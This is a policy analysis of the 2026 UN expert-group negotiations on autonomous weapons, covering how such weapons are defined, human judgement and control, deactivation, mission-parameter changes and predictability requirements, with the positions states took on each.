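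The group's drafts differed on whether a weapon must be able to "identify" a target to meet the definition. The July 2024 version required only that it can "select and engage" a target, as does a definition quoted by Sari (2026) in a working paper on target selection. In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on "identify and/or select, and engage", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress. Later versions required all three functions. Each added requirement can narrow the definition, because a weapon might fall outside it if a state gives that one task to a person and leaves the rest to the machine.

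Acheson reported in January 2026 that the Chair had added a subparagraph to address fears of a narrower scope. Its first sentence keeps a system within the definition even if people have designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets for it. Giving a drone a list of tank types therefore does not take it outside the definition.

The adopted text only requires that the system "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a person operating it. On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, the Chair stated for the record that he understood capability to govern the whole definition, according to the United Nations transcript. On his reading, neither the purpose for which the system was designed nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on those two criteria and had not adopted them.

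Under the Chair's interpretation, a drone counts if it has a mode in which it finds and attacks targets alone, even if its crew usually flies it by hand. The Phalanx gun also counts if it can shoot down a crewed aircraft. No delegation contradicted the Chair at that meeting, but his interpretation is not part of the text, and a government could later argue for a different one.

The definition refers to loss of life, but the Chair said that its main sentence, read together with a second subparagraph on effects, includes any system with the necessary capability whenever someone uses it. A drone able to kill is thus covered even when it destroys an unmanned radar. When the Chair proposed the words "with lethal force", Belgium worried about weapons with no inherent lethal capability, such as cyber weapons. The adopted wording does not resolve that concern.

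In EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that the emphasis on capability could make the definition very broad. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, another system may confirm it and a third may fire, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. If any component capable of contributing counts, a surveillance radar might become part of an autonomous weapon and need legal review as such. Sari is not sure that governments intended this. Such networks also strengthen the case for controlling effects, since an officer may not know in advance which machines will take part in an attack.

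### The exception for specific targets

The definition excludes a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets" themselves. Whether a system is covered therefore depends on the attack as well as the machine. The same drone can be covered when its crew sends it to hunt for tanks, but not when they send it against a tank they have already found.

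In the United Nations session of 31 August, the Chair explained that he had rejected the phrase "group of specific targets" because it would have treated each member of the group as an individual target. On 4 September he stated for the record that a specific group is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. But according to the United Nations transcript, he said the exception does not apply if the system decides which objects within a category to attack. Without this clarification, a commander could have named "all enemy vehicles" as the group and exempted the weapon from the rules.

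Norway had worked through several cases on 1 September, after talking to the Chair and other delegations. Its examples and the debate about the exception lead to the following results:

| Instruction to the system | Is it covered by the definition? |
|---|---|
| Attack the enemy vehicle with this number plate | No, because a person chose the target |
| Attack that convoy of tanks on that road | No, because a person chose the group |
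| Attack any enemy vehicle in this valley | Yes, because the system chooses within a category |
| Attack combatants A, B and C, who are in different parts of the battlefield | Yes according to Norway, but the Chair's recorded understanding leaves room for doubt |
| Find and attack one known car at some time in the next week | Disputed: no on Israel's argument, yes on Brazil's |

The case of the three combatants is hard because a person has chosen each of them. Norway thought that a convoy is a specific group because its members share a place and a time, which A, B and C do not. Under the Chair's later explanation, the personnel need only have determined the grouping, and a list of three people is arguably a grouping.

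Brazil and Israel disagreed about how much it matters that a person chose the target. Brazil did not want a weapon to escape the rules just because someone had named its target, if the operators knew nothing about the circumstances of the attack. A general's car, for example, might be carrying his children when it is attacked. Israel replied that the essential question is who determines the target. Once a person has done so, it said in the United Nations session of 1 September, a human has already made the critical judgement.

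The Chair had tried to meet Brazil's concern by requiring people to determine the moment of engagement as well. China objected that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War and their operators never know the exact moment. The addition would have brought many non-autonomous weapons under the definition. The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "timing of attack", and Brazil could accept either. Singapore suggested that people should only have to take the anticipated circumstances into account, because nobody can determine the weather or the enemy's behaviour. Brazil thought this would defeat the purpose. The understanding the Chair recorded on 4 September explains who must choose the group and does not mention circumstances.

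France and Denmark noted that IHL applies to an attack whether or not the weapon meets the definition. A weapon that falls under the exception is exempt only from the additional clauses, including those on control and human judgement.

### The legal assessment of an attack

No delegation in these debates proposed to let a machine decide whether an attack is lawful. Even Czechia, one of the more flexible governments on indirect control, told the United Nations meeting that technical systems may recognise and classify objects but must not take over the legal assessment. A machine may report that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, but people must decide under what conditions rocket launchers are lawful targets and whether to send the machine into a particular situation. Mexico likewise said that human beings must make the legal and contextual assessments.

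The governments differ on what this assessment has to contain. The United States always wants an assessment of the anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects. But it does not think existing law requires a specific determination that the attack will be legal, or that such a determination is always possible in practice. Israel feared that the August wording might require a human determination for each use.

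Russia and China wanted the draft to be less detailed. It called for a responsible chain of command, including a human assessment of the legal obligations that apply when a system identifies, selects and engages targets. Russia proposed ending the clause after the chain of command, and China proposed deleting everything after the words "in particular". China argued that states understand legal obligations differently and that no uniform standard is possible. These cuts would keep the requirement for a responsible chain of command but remove the explicit requirement that a person assess the legal obligations.

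### Targets, time, area and scale

People also set the limits within which the machine operates on its own. The August suggestions named the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the scale of the operation. The ICRC said in the United Nations afternoon session that these limits are already mild, because they set no maximum area or time, and because the word "can" means that users must be able to restrict the system but need not do so in every case. It also said the limits reflect what armed forces already do with existing weapons.

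India wanted to replace "restricting" with "adjusting", which it considered more neutral, while the United States wanted to add "adjust" to the existing wording. The American delegate explained that changing the time or place of an attack is sometimes better than shortening it or shrinking its area. The addition is reasonable, because moving an attack on a bridge from noon to three in the morning may save more lives than any limit on the weapon. But "adjust" would be a poor replacement for "restricting", because it could also mean making the area larger.

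China would have kept only the limit on types of target, because in its view the test is whether an attack satisfies the legal principles. But a limit on target types does little by itself. A drone restricted to military radars could search a whole country for a month, and its crew would know less every day about who was near the radars. Article 36 sees a more specific benefit in limiting target types, which is that a weapon allowed to attack fewer kinds of object can mistake fewer civilian objects for targets.

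The group split most clearly over the number of engagements, meaning how many attacks a system may carry out by itself. Under the July 2024 draft, states were to limit this number. The Chair deleted this limit in August 2026, explaining that the group did not agree on whether it was needed in addition to a reference to scale.

| Position on the engagement limit, 1 September 2026 | Who took it |
|---|---|
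| Restore it | Norway, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, the ICRC |
| Regret its loss and look for another formulation | Mexico |
| Support or welcome the deletion | Denmark, Türkiye, Italy, South Korea, Germany, Czechia, Spain, Russia |

Norway called the limit on the number of attacks a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with the commander's intent, because the system would need some kind of new authorisation once it reached that number. Nigeria considered it a concrete safeguard. Egypt valued it as one of the few limits in the text that anyone could count and verify, and Ireland valued it as one of the few that restrict how long a machine can act on an old decision. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes it among the operational restrictions that states should keep.

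Those who welcomed the deletion argued that a number is a poor guide to legality. Czechia gave the example of a defence system that must stop many incoming threats in a very short time. Türkiye said that fixing a number in advance is impractical when several platforms work together. Italy thought the limit would be an ineffective control and could lead to the proliferation of systems, presumably because armed forces would buy more weapons to get around a cap on each.

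Czechia's example would be decisive against a fixed maximum for all weapons, but nobody had proposed one. Under the deleted wording, a ship's captain could have allowed two hundred engagements against missiles, and an officer sending a drone over a town could have allowed only one. Germany and South Korea argued more convincingly that "scale" already covers the number of engagements. Norway agreed but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. "Scale" could also refer to the number of drones or the size of the force, so a state could limit the scale of an operation without limiting how many times each drone could attack.

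The revised draft probably did not restore the limit. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair said one of the measures in his revised draft was now essentially in line with the GGE's 2023 report. The transcript omits the subparagraph's letter, but the measure's place in the list suggests he meant the limits on use. For those, the 2023 report named types of target, duration and the scope of an operation.

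### Who may change the limits

Limits are of little use if the machine can change them, so the drafts required a person to carry out or authorise any substantial change to a system's mission parameters. Belgium pointed out that this could be any person, such as an employee of the manufacturer who approves a new target area proposed by the system, and wanted to specify a human operating the system. India asked where the threshold for a "substantial" change lay. New Zealand preferred "materially modified", to include small changes with important consequences, and the Chair's draft of 3 September used the word "material".

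Israel objected to the requirement itself. It said that lawful updates could be made within predefined limits without real-time human involvement, and proposed to forbid only changes that would violate international humanitarian law. This would have allowed a machine to change its own limits as long as the result was lawful, whereas most governments want a person to judge whether the result is lawful.

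Before the report was adopted, Türkiye said that it read the clause as not ruling out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised, including navigation and self-protection (United Nations transcript, 4 September). Self-protection is more worrying than navigation because it could include firing at whatever threatens the system. A person would then have approved a general permission to shoot back, and the machine would choose the target.

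### The two limits the ICRC found missing

In its August paper, the ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two further limits. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people, and to restrict all others to use against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

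The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The machine would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise fighters who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. Article 36 adds that a person's status depends on context and can change, so programmers cannot capture it in a target profile. The ICRC also fears that armed groups or criminals would obtain such weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

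Other supporters of a prohibition rely more on ethics. At the United Nations session of 31 August, Sri Lanka demanded an unconditional ban on systems designed to target humans, to prevent what it called digital dehumanisation. The Holy See wanted to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons whose use can be expected to kill civilians incidentally. That would be much stricter than IHL, which permits some incidental deaths if they are not excessive. The ICRC's version of the prohibition would still let a machine attack a tank with soldiers inside, because the target profile represents the tank, not the soldiers.

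The restriction to military objects is based on a distinction in existing law. A tank is a military objective by nature. A civilian bus can become one by use while it carries soldiers, but it stops being one when they get off. If a machine is given the bus as a target in the morning and strikes in the afternoon, it may hit a bus full of commuters. A tank is much less likely to change status, so a decision to target one stays valid for longer.

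This protection would limit armed forces, whose autonomous weapons could not attack a commandeered lorry, a bridge on a supply route or a house with a machine gun in the window, although all of these can be lawful targets. People would have to choose such targets themselves. The restriction is not radical, since it was in the Chair's drafts of May and December 2025, and its later removal disappointed both Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC. The July 2026 draft also left out the ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch, which wants such a ban too, was prepared to leave it to future negotiations.

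## When a person must decide, and whether the system can be stopped

Any decision to attack becomes less reliable as time passes after launch, though more slowly for a tank than for a bus. For example, an officer may study a valley and launch a drone at 8 a.m., and the drone may fire at 2 p.m. on whatever it finds there. Governments disagree about whether her judgement at launch can cover the later strike, and whether she must still be able to call the drone back before it fires.

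### The possible moments of judgement

| Moment | What a person can decide then | Who stressed it in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | What the weapon can recognise, and when it shuts itself down | Czechia, the United Kingdom, Israel, France; China for deactivation |
| Planning | Targets, area, duration and the harm to expect | The United States, Canada, Czechia, Israel |
| Activation | Whether to send this system into this situation now | Israel, and the Chair's August wording as its critics read it |
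| Operation | Whether the earlier judgement still holds, and whether to stop | Ireland, Norway, Austria, Pakistan; Sri Lanka, which wanted continuous oversight |
| After an attack | Whether the system may attack again | Norway, through a limit on the number of engagements |

Most governments named more than one of these moments. Czechia counted even legal reviews and testing as indirect control, and concluded that people need not limit their judgement to the moment just before each engagement (United Nations transcript, morning of 1 September). Egypt and the European Union wanted judgement and control throughout a system's life cycle. Cameroon said that control should not be a single act at the moment of launch (United Nations transcript, afternoon of 1 September).

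Hardly anyone asked for constant supervision. Ireland and Norway, which wanted the strictest rules on timing, both included a sentence in their proposals saying that the text did not imply constant direct human control. Türkiye and China, which wanted looser rules, asked the Chair to restore the same sentence from an earlier draft. Stop Killer Robots also accepted it. Sri Lanka was the clearest exception, arguing that a responsible chain of command and timely deactivation require control in real time. The dispute was therefore mostly about whether a judgement made during planning can stop being valid while the system is still operating, and what a person must be able to do if it does.

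States removed references to design and development from the report during the final negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The adopted report still includes legal reviews of new weapons, so it partly covers this earliest stage.

### The clause "provided they determine"

The Chair had added the condition "provided they determine" in August so that somebody would judge whether the use of a system complies with IHL. He told delegations on 1 September that the condition mattered especially for indirect control, which he considered permissible only if people had determined this. Nigeria and Ukraine supported the condition, while others objected to it for opposite reasons.

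The United States and Israel thought the clause required too much. The United States objected in the United Nations morning session that existing law requires no specific determination of legality. Israel said the clause contradicted the idea of indirect control. It proposed dropping the determination and requiring only that the system's use comply with international humanitarian law.

The American objection has some force. A ship's crew that switches on its automatic gun as missiles approach makes no separate legal finding and isn't expected to, because the officers who wrote the ship's standing orders have already considered the law. Israel's alternative is harder to defend. The rules on attacks cover what attackers expect to happen and what they do to find out, as well as what happens. A commander who launches a drone without looking at the map has not taken the precautions the law demands,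 even if he happens to kill no civilians. A text that mentions only the outcome would not distinguish him from a careful commander.

Other governments thought the clause was too weak. New Zealand wanted people to determine that the use "will be carried out in compliance" with the law, which would tie the determination to the conduct of the attack. Pakistan feared that the determination could replace control, partly because the words "provided that" introduce a condition. Austria rejected any wording that suggested a one-off authorisation in advance was enough, and wanted the paragraph to mention changing circumstances and reassessment explicitly. Brazil and Ecuador also said that a prior assessment would not be enough.

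New Zealand's change would have improved the link between the finding and the attack, but it did not address the time that could pass between them. An officer could determine at eight o'clock, correctly given what she knew, that an operation will be carried out lawfully, but a road in the area could fill with refugees at noon.

### Whether a judgement can go stale

In the United Nations afternoon session, Norway's delegate objected to the clause because he read it as suggesting that a determination before activation is enough. He said this can be true but is not always, and cited the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which in Norway's view requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

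Another duty in the same article supports Norway even more directly. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. This duty evidently presupposes that somebody might notice a change and be able to act on it. But the words "becomes apparent" leave a gap. If nobody watches the valley after eight o'clock, a state could argue that nothing became apparent and the duty to cancel never arose. The duty of constant care closes part of this gap, because a commander who takes care would arrange to hear about refugees if he can.

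The United States, Israel and Türkiye took part in the talks but are not parties to the protocol, so Article 57 does not bind them as treaty law. On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said for the record that it understood the mandatory wording in the text as applying to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations (United Nations transcript). Many states regard the core of the article as customary law, which binds all states, but Norway cannot settle the matter by citing the protocol alone.

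Ireland made an argument that does not depend on any treaty. It said on 31 August that the longer a system operates and the more space it covers, the more the operator's assessment of the target degrades (United Nations transcript). The next day it added that a judgement made once, before activation, becomes less meaningful as the gap between that judgement and the use of force widens. This is hard to dispute, and the United States said it appreciated the concern.

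However, the argument does not by itself prove that someone must be able to intervene, because shorter missions would also help. If a drone may search an empty stretch of desert for only twenty minutes, there is little time for the officer's judgement to become outdated, and a recall button adds little. Ireland asked for both a retained power to intervene and a limit on the number of engagements. A state that rejects the power to intervene has more reason to accept strict limits on area and duration, but several of the governments that resisted it also wanted those limits to be optional.

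### Care and capacity

Ireland proposed to replace the proviso with two requirements. People would have to keep the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects comply with the law in the circumstances of use. They would also have to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system was operating (United Nations transcript). The Irish delegate said this differed from constant direct control and that existing state practice already met the standard. The proposal was meant to prevent a single determination before activation from "standing in for human judgment indefinitely".

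Pakistan's distinction between care and capacity is the clearest reason to ask for capacity as well as judgement. Pakistan and the United States agreed that people must give effect to their judgements. According to Pakistan, their remaining disagreement was about what "giving effect" requires.

Suppose two commanders study the same intelligence, consult the same lawyer and send drones over the same valley for four hours. After two hours, an ambulance convoy drives in. One commander can recall her drone, but the other cannot because his has no radio receiver. Both have complied if the law requires only care in preparing the attack, but only the first has complied if it also requires the ability to stop the attack once it has begun.

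A defender of the American view could reply that care already includes this, because a careful commander would not send a drone he cannot recall into a valley with a public road, at least not for four hours. That is a reasonable account of what care ought to mean, and applied strictly it would lead to many of the same results as Pakistan's standard. But each state would still decide afterwards how careful its own officers had been. The capacity to stop a drone is easier to check, because an inspector can find out whether the drone has a receiver and whether the stop command works.

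Requiring only the capacity to intervene also has a weakness, because an operator with forty drones and one screen may have a working stop button for each drone but no realistic chance of knowing which one to press. Ireland's text required people to keep the power to act but did not say that anyone had to be watching. Cuba's suggestions that morning referred to the "effective capacity" for human intervention, correction or deactivation. The word "effective" would have helped, though Cuba did not define it.

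### Air defence and the point of no return

In the United Nations afternoon session, Singapore's delegate objected to the Irish text. He said that giving effect to judgements throughout the operation seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy. He also considered such control impossible in practice, and gave air defence as an example.

He was right about a single engagement, because nobody can reliably question and overrule a computer's classification of an incoming missile in three seconds. But a system's operation usually lasts much longer than one engagement. A ship's crew may leave its gun in automatic mode for an hour, and they can switch the mode off when a passenger aircraft approaches or the threat has passed. Singapore's example therefore shows that people cannot have the capacity to intervene at every instant, but it does not show that they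 can do without that capacity for the whole operation.

Finland said that every weapon has a point of no return, which raises a similar problem. A soldier cannot call back a bullet, for example. If "throughout the operation" meant until the moment of impact, the Irish rule would forbid almost every weapon that leaves its user's hand, which Ireland cannot have intended. Finland wanted to delete those words if the group adopted the proposal.

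The onboard intelligence that Finland mentioned, which could still abort an attack after that point, helps in some cases. A missile that turns away when its camera detects a red cross is applying a judgement people made in advance, that it must not strike medical vehicles. But onboard intelligence cannot by itself apply a judgement that people make after launch. If headquarters then learns that the enemy in the valley has agreed to surrender, somebody must be able to signal the missile to stop the attack.

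Germany, which otherwise found the Irish wording simpler and preferable, had already proposed the same cut. It feared that "throughout the operation of the system" might imply constant direct control or oversight, which IHL does not require. The shorter version would still have obliged people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement, and it would have kept the phrase that Brazil valued most. But without a reference to time, a state could say that its officers had the capacity when they pressed the launch button, and that this was enough. The cut would have removed one ambiguity but introduced another, on the point that Ireland had originally raised.

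Norway tried to save the longer version. Its delegate told Singapore that the wording meant only that, if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the outcome to the system at that time, and that it did not imply a need for constant direct human control. Norway also offered an amended text, under which people can exercise control at different stages of the life cycle and must retain the capacity "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

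This reply answers most of Singapore's objection. The law does not call for a new judgement in the three seconds before a missile hits the ship, so on Norway's reading nobody needs the capacity to act then. Over a town, where families may come out of a cellar at any time, a new judgement may be needed during most of the flight. The capacity required would depend on the situation, as governments that speak of context say they want.

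Nobody knows in advance when circumstances will change. A drone may lose its radio link for half an hour, and a bus may arrive during that time. To comply with Norway's text, a commander would have to keep the drone away from places where this could happen, fit it with a mechanism that stops it when the link fails, or limit the mission so tightly that a new judgement is unlikely to be needed. Armed forces could do each of these things, but they would lose some effectiveness. So although Norway was right that its proposal did not amount to constant control, it would still restrict what Singapore, Finland and Israel could field, as those countries said.

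### Feasible measures to stop a system

The Irish and Norwegian texts concerned the general clause on control. The list of measures after it included a more practical provision, which called for people to be able to deactivate or neutralise a system "in a timely manner". AI researchers study a related property called interruptibility.

Spain and the United Arab Emirates supported the reference to timeliness, and Italy valued the provision as additional protection. The ICRC regarded it as a minimum, because here too the word "can" required only that users have the option. India's delegate, however, said that it may not always be possible to deactivate a weapon, let alone in time, depending on its design. He added that people can redirect a system to another target or purpose, and asked for less prescriptive wording.

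The United States objected to the words "in a timely manner". Its delegate said in the afternoon session that IHL "does not abstractly impose time limits on the operation of weapon systems". The United States proposed measures to neutralise or deactivate a system, to the extent feasible, when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. It modelled this on Article 6(3) of Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which deals with mines scattered from aircraft or artillery.

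The objection seems to misread the clause. "In a timely manner" most naturally describes how quickly people can stop a system when they need to, not how long it may run. Even on the American reading, the law of mines contains counterexamples. A Hague convention of 1907 allowed navies to lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines became harmless within an hour of the navy losing control of them. Amended Protocol II requires at least nine in ten scattered anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within thirty days. Article 6(3), which the United States chose as its model, is more lenient and covers other scattered mines, chiefly those against vehicles. The general rules on attacks contain no fixed times, as the American delegate said, but states have set such limits for particular weapons when they thought the danger justified it. Ukraine, apparently speaking about the same clause, also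 saw parallels in the Hague texts of 1907.

The American trigger for deactivation is also too narrow to protect civilians on its own. A drone hunting tanks beside a school still serves its military purpose when the pupils come outside, so the trigger would not apply. The United States dealt with such cases in a second proposal, presented as a response to Ireland's concern about the passage of time. People would "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or would monitor the system and intervene by other means, when the rules on attacks require it, but again only to the extent feasible. The American delegate mentioned India's point about the variety of ways to abort, and an agreed conclusion in the group's 2019 report that these rules could require intervention where feasible.

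This second proposal covers more than the Chair's clause, which mentioned only deactivation and neutralisation. A commander who can redirect a drone from the school to an empty field has a better option than one who can only switch it off, perhaps while it is above the playground. The proposal is also closer to Ireland's idea of retained capacity than the American objections to a required determination suggest. The remaining difference is the phrase "to the extent feasible".

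Feasibility has a settled meaning in this field. Amended Protocol II defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, so a measure can be inconvenient and still be feasible. The United States explained that commanders must always assess an attack's effects and limit harm to civilians, but that feasibility would affect how thoroughly they can do so. However, it is sometimes not feasible at all to deactivate a system or intervene in its operation.

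That is true of a missile in its last seconds, but what is feasible in battle depends largely on what engineers built years earlier. If a manufacturer leaves out the radio receiver to save weight, a commander cannot recall the drone and can truthfully say that recalling it was not feasible. The rule on mines avoids this problem because it applies feasibility to the mine's equipment, so a state has to consider a self-destruction mechanism before using the mine. The American wording for autonomous systems did not specify whether states should assess feasibility at the design stage or only during the attack.

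China's delegate observed that some small systems deactivate automatically after they lose their connection, and proposed that, at the design stage, developers include appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". A built-in mechanism has a considerable advantage over a button in a distant command post because it works when a recall signal cannot get through. But it also gives the enemy a reason to jam the signal, since doing so would bring down the whole fleet. The words "as needed" would let the state that develops the weapon decide whether to include these capabilities. The Chinese wording also placed no duty on users, so an officer could comply with it without knowing how to stop the drone she was using.

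In the revised draft of 3 September, the Chair added the words "as feasible" to another part of the text, the paragraph on factors that people should consider when they exercise judgement, such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. According to the United Nations afternoon transcript, Sri Lanka argued that this turned a legal duty into a discretionary preference and could excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting. Stop Killer Robots was also concerned about the words.

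Sri Lanka overstated the legal effect, given what "feasible" means in the existing protocols. The qualifier was still badly placed, because it makes much less sense for a duty to think about something than for a physical action. An officer under fire may lack the means to recall a drone, but she can nearly always give some thought to what it can do.

### Changing the mission while it runs

The power to stop a system lets people withdraw a permission they have given it. The rule that a person must carry out or authorise substantial changes to the mission parameters prevents the system from extending that permission itself. Delegations disagreed about who that person should be, how large a change had to be to count as substantial, and when the rule should apply.

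The July draft applied the rule only to systems "active in an operational context". The Chair removed this limit in August because he thought changes initiated and approved by the system itself were undesirable at any time (United Nations transcript). Germany and Denmark agreed. Italy supported the rule because a system that keeps learning after activation could rewrite the parameters people had entered, and so attack a target nobody intended.

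Türkiye asked to restore the limit. It argued that the wider rule would have real consequences for systems that must finish a mission or defend themselves when communications fail or the enemy attacks them electronically. But those situations occur during operations, where the rule applied under both versions, so restoring the old words would not have helped. Türkiye also proposed a more useful alternative, which would have allowed a person to authorise either the modification or the "subsequent use of the modified system". That works well for a software update at the base, because the officer who launches the updated drone takes responsibility for the change. It would be hard to apply to a drone under jamming, which would change its parameters and act on them in the same flight, before anyone could authorise the subsequent use.

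China feared that the rule could lead to constant human control, since it seemed to exclude reliable authorisation in advance. The drafts did not say when a person had to authorise a change. An officer might tell a drone before launch to search a second valley if the first is empty. That move could be called an authorised modification or part of the original mission, but either way a person has considered the second valley. If the drone instead picks a third valley because its software rates it as promising, no person has considered searching there.

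The American delegate called the clause problematic in practice and in law, and found it difficult to see how such a measure could always be necessary. South Africa accepted human authorisation but asked for flexibility on fast-changing battlefields. Spain did not object to the clause but thought the limits on targets, area and duration already covered it. Those limits cover it only partly, because without the clause the machine could change them.

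Timing also matters in assessing the proposals by Belgium and Israel. Belgium wanted the operator to authorise changes, and the operator is more likely than the manufacturer's employee to know what is happening at that moment where the system is being used. Israel's rule would prohibit only unlawful changes, so people might find out whether a change was lawful only after the machine had made it.

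### From the last draft to the adopted report

By 3 September the delegations had moved closer on the general clause. The Chair said that his revised version reflected informal talks held the previous evening, and that many could accept it, although some concerns remained (United Nations transcript). India thought the group had reached a provisional understanding on the human element but wanted more discussion of the measures. Pakistan said the general clause was one of the few parts that still needed work. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to accept a weaker text.

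When the Chair summarised the adopted provision on "control and human judgement" the following week, he did not name a moment at which a person must decide (United Nations transcript). Human Rights Watch's list of what states cut does not include deactivation, which suggests that some form of that measure survived. Austria had ruled out a one-off authorisation, and Israel had objected to requiring a determination for each use. Neither blocked the report, so each presumably found a reading it could accept.

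Türkiye put on record that it reads the rule on mission parameters (paragraph 36(d) on the last day of talks) as allowing autonomous functions within parameters "previously authorized by a human being". No other delegation commented on this reading before the Chair suspended the meeting (United Nations transcript). Under this reading, an officer who sets broad enough parameters before launch never has to authorise a change.

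## What the person must know about the system

An officer who sends a drone to attack rocket launchers in a valley has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. To do this, she needs to know how many people live there and how the drone behaves, including how often it mistakes a tractor for a launcher, how far the fragments fly, and whether fog makes the mistakes more frequent. Without this knowledge, she can only guess at the harm she must weigh against the military advantage.

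Switzerland asked the Group of Governmental Experts how anyone could comply with the law, for instance when assessing collateral damage, without being able to predict a system's effects (United Nations transcript, afternoon of 3 September 2026). Utrecht University, an observer, had argued the day before that the duties to take precautions and to weigh civilian harm rest on the assumption that attackers can foresee the effects of an attack, though it conceded that no treaty on the conduct of war lists predictability as a separate requirement (United Nations transcript, afternoon of 2 September).

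Israel wanted less emphasis on foresight and asked the Chair to delete "anticipated" from the draft's ban on using systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Its delegate said that Article 51 of Additional Protocol I refers only to limiting effects, and that the unexpected often happens on the battlefield (United Nations transcript, morning of 2 September). This is true, but the same article also forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, and a commander cannot form that expectation without some idea of what the weapon will do.

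### Four properties of a system

The Chair's drafts stated that people need a system to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but did not define these terms. Nottingham University, another observer, proposed definitions on 3 September. The middle column of this table paraphrases them.

| Property | Meaning | A system that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People can anticipate what the system will do in foreseeable conditions | A shell that fails to explode one time in five: gunners can plan for the duds, but the shell is not reliable |
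| Reliability | The system is likely to function correctly | A drone that finds the right vehicle in 98 of 100 trials: if nobody knows what caused the two errors, its next error is not predictable |
| Traceability | People can record and later reconstruct what went into the system and what it did | A drone with a log showing that it took a tractor for a launcher at 2:03 p.m.: if no engineer can say why, the error is not explainable |
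| Explainability | People can understand the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour | A gun that fires at anything above a set speed: the rule is simple, but without a recorder its shots are not traceable |

The British delegation explained that "traceable" refers to reconstructing a system's history, the data used to build it and the logic behind its outputs. The word does not generally refer to tracing a weapon back to a responsible person.

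Pakistan gave the clearest account of why a text on human control needs predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. People can determine beforehand that an attack will be lawful only if they can predict how the system will behave, and that determination is meaningful only if the system then consistently behaves as predicted. After the attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to find out what happened. Pakistan called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between the clauses on control and those on accountability.

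For the officer in the valley, predictability matters most. A reliability score is an average over the conditions of the trials, so a drone that was right 98 times in 100 may have been right every time in sunshine and much less often in fog. If she is attacking in fog, she needs to know how often the drone was right in fog.

### How the clause came back and was lost again

In an earlier version of its rolling text, the GGE on LAWS asked states to ensure that effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". In the December 2025 version, the group used none of those four adjectives, but still said that the people responsible should be able to anticipate a system's effects adequately and that states should ensure that people understood its capabilities and limitations.

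According to Acheson, some participants at an online consultation in January 2026 said that the language was missing. Human Rights Watch asked the Chair to reinsert it because these properties are essential to making human control meaningful. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement of 4 March, Stop Killer Robots suggested that if the words could not return to the section on control, they could go into the one on testing and training.

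The Chair added them in the July draft, as paragraph 39(c). The ICRC argued that this clause and the ban on effects that people cannot anticipate together put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. In August the Chair removed "adequately", which some delegations found ambiguous, and added that a system's effects, as well as its functioning, must be predictable. Delegations debated the revised clause, now paragraph 40(c), on 2 September.

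| Position on 2 September 2026 | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Keep all four terms | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Belgium, Austria, Chile, Peru, Armenia, the ICRC |
| Add a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently" | France, Australia, Singapore, Japan, Türkiye |
| Keep explainability and drop traceability | United Kingdom |
| Work with predictability and reliability, with reservations about the other two | India, Israel, United Arab Emirates |
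| Keep only reliability | China, and the United States in its counter-proposal |
| Define predictability, traceability and explainability before accepting them | Russia |

The objectors mainly argued that these are not agreed terms of IHL. India said they lack a common interpretation and that nobody really knows what "explainable" and "traceable" would require of weapon designers. The United States went further and said that no rule of IHL contains an abstract requirement to understand a weapon. But it was willing to work with some of the concepts if the text tied them to the rules on attacks. China objected instead that the terms could interfere in matters each country should regulate for itself.

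The objectors were right that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. The United Kingdom agreed, though it added that they are widely used technical terms and wanted to keep some of them. Terms without a distinct legal meaning can still belong in a text on weapons. Ireland pointed out that Amended Protocol II contains technical design specifications that go well beyond general IHL. The clause said only that states "should" ensure these properties.

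The complaint about missing definitions would be stronger if the objectors had responded to the definitions they were offered. Russia had said it was ready to help define the terms. Nottingham University read out its definitions the next day, but none of the governments that spoke on the clause discussed them. They had hardly any time to do so, with little more than a day left.

The demand for a qualifier such as "adequately" is easier to accept. Türkiye said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that the unqualified term could be read as a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, even one that people operate. France thought total explainability might be neither possible nor necessary. Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability is unachievable and was open to qualifiers. Australia's standard for adequacy was that the system should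 be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law. By that standard, a drone that is predictable enough to use over an empty desert might not be predictable enough to use over a town.

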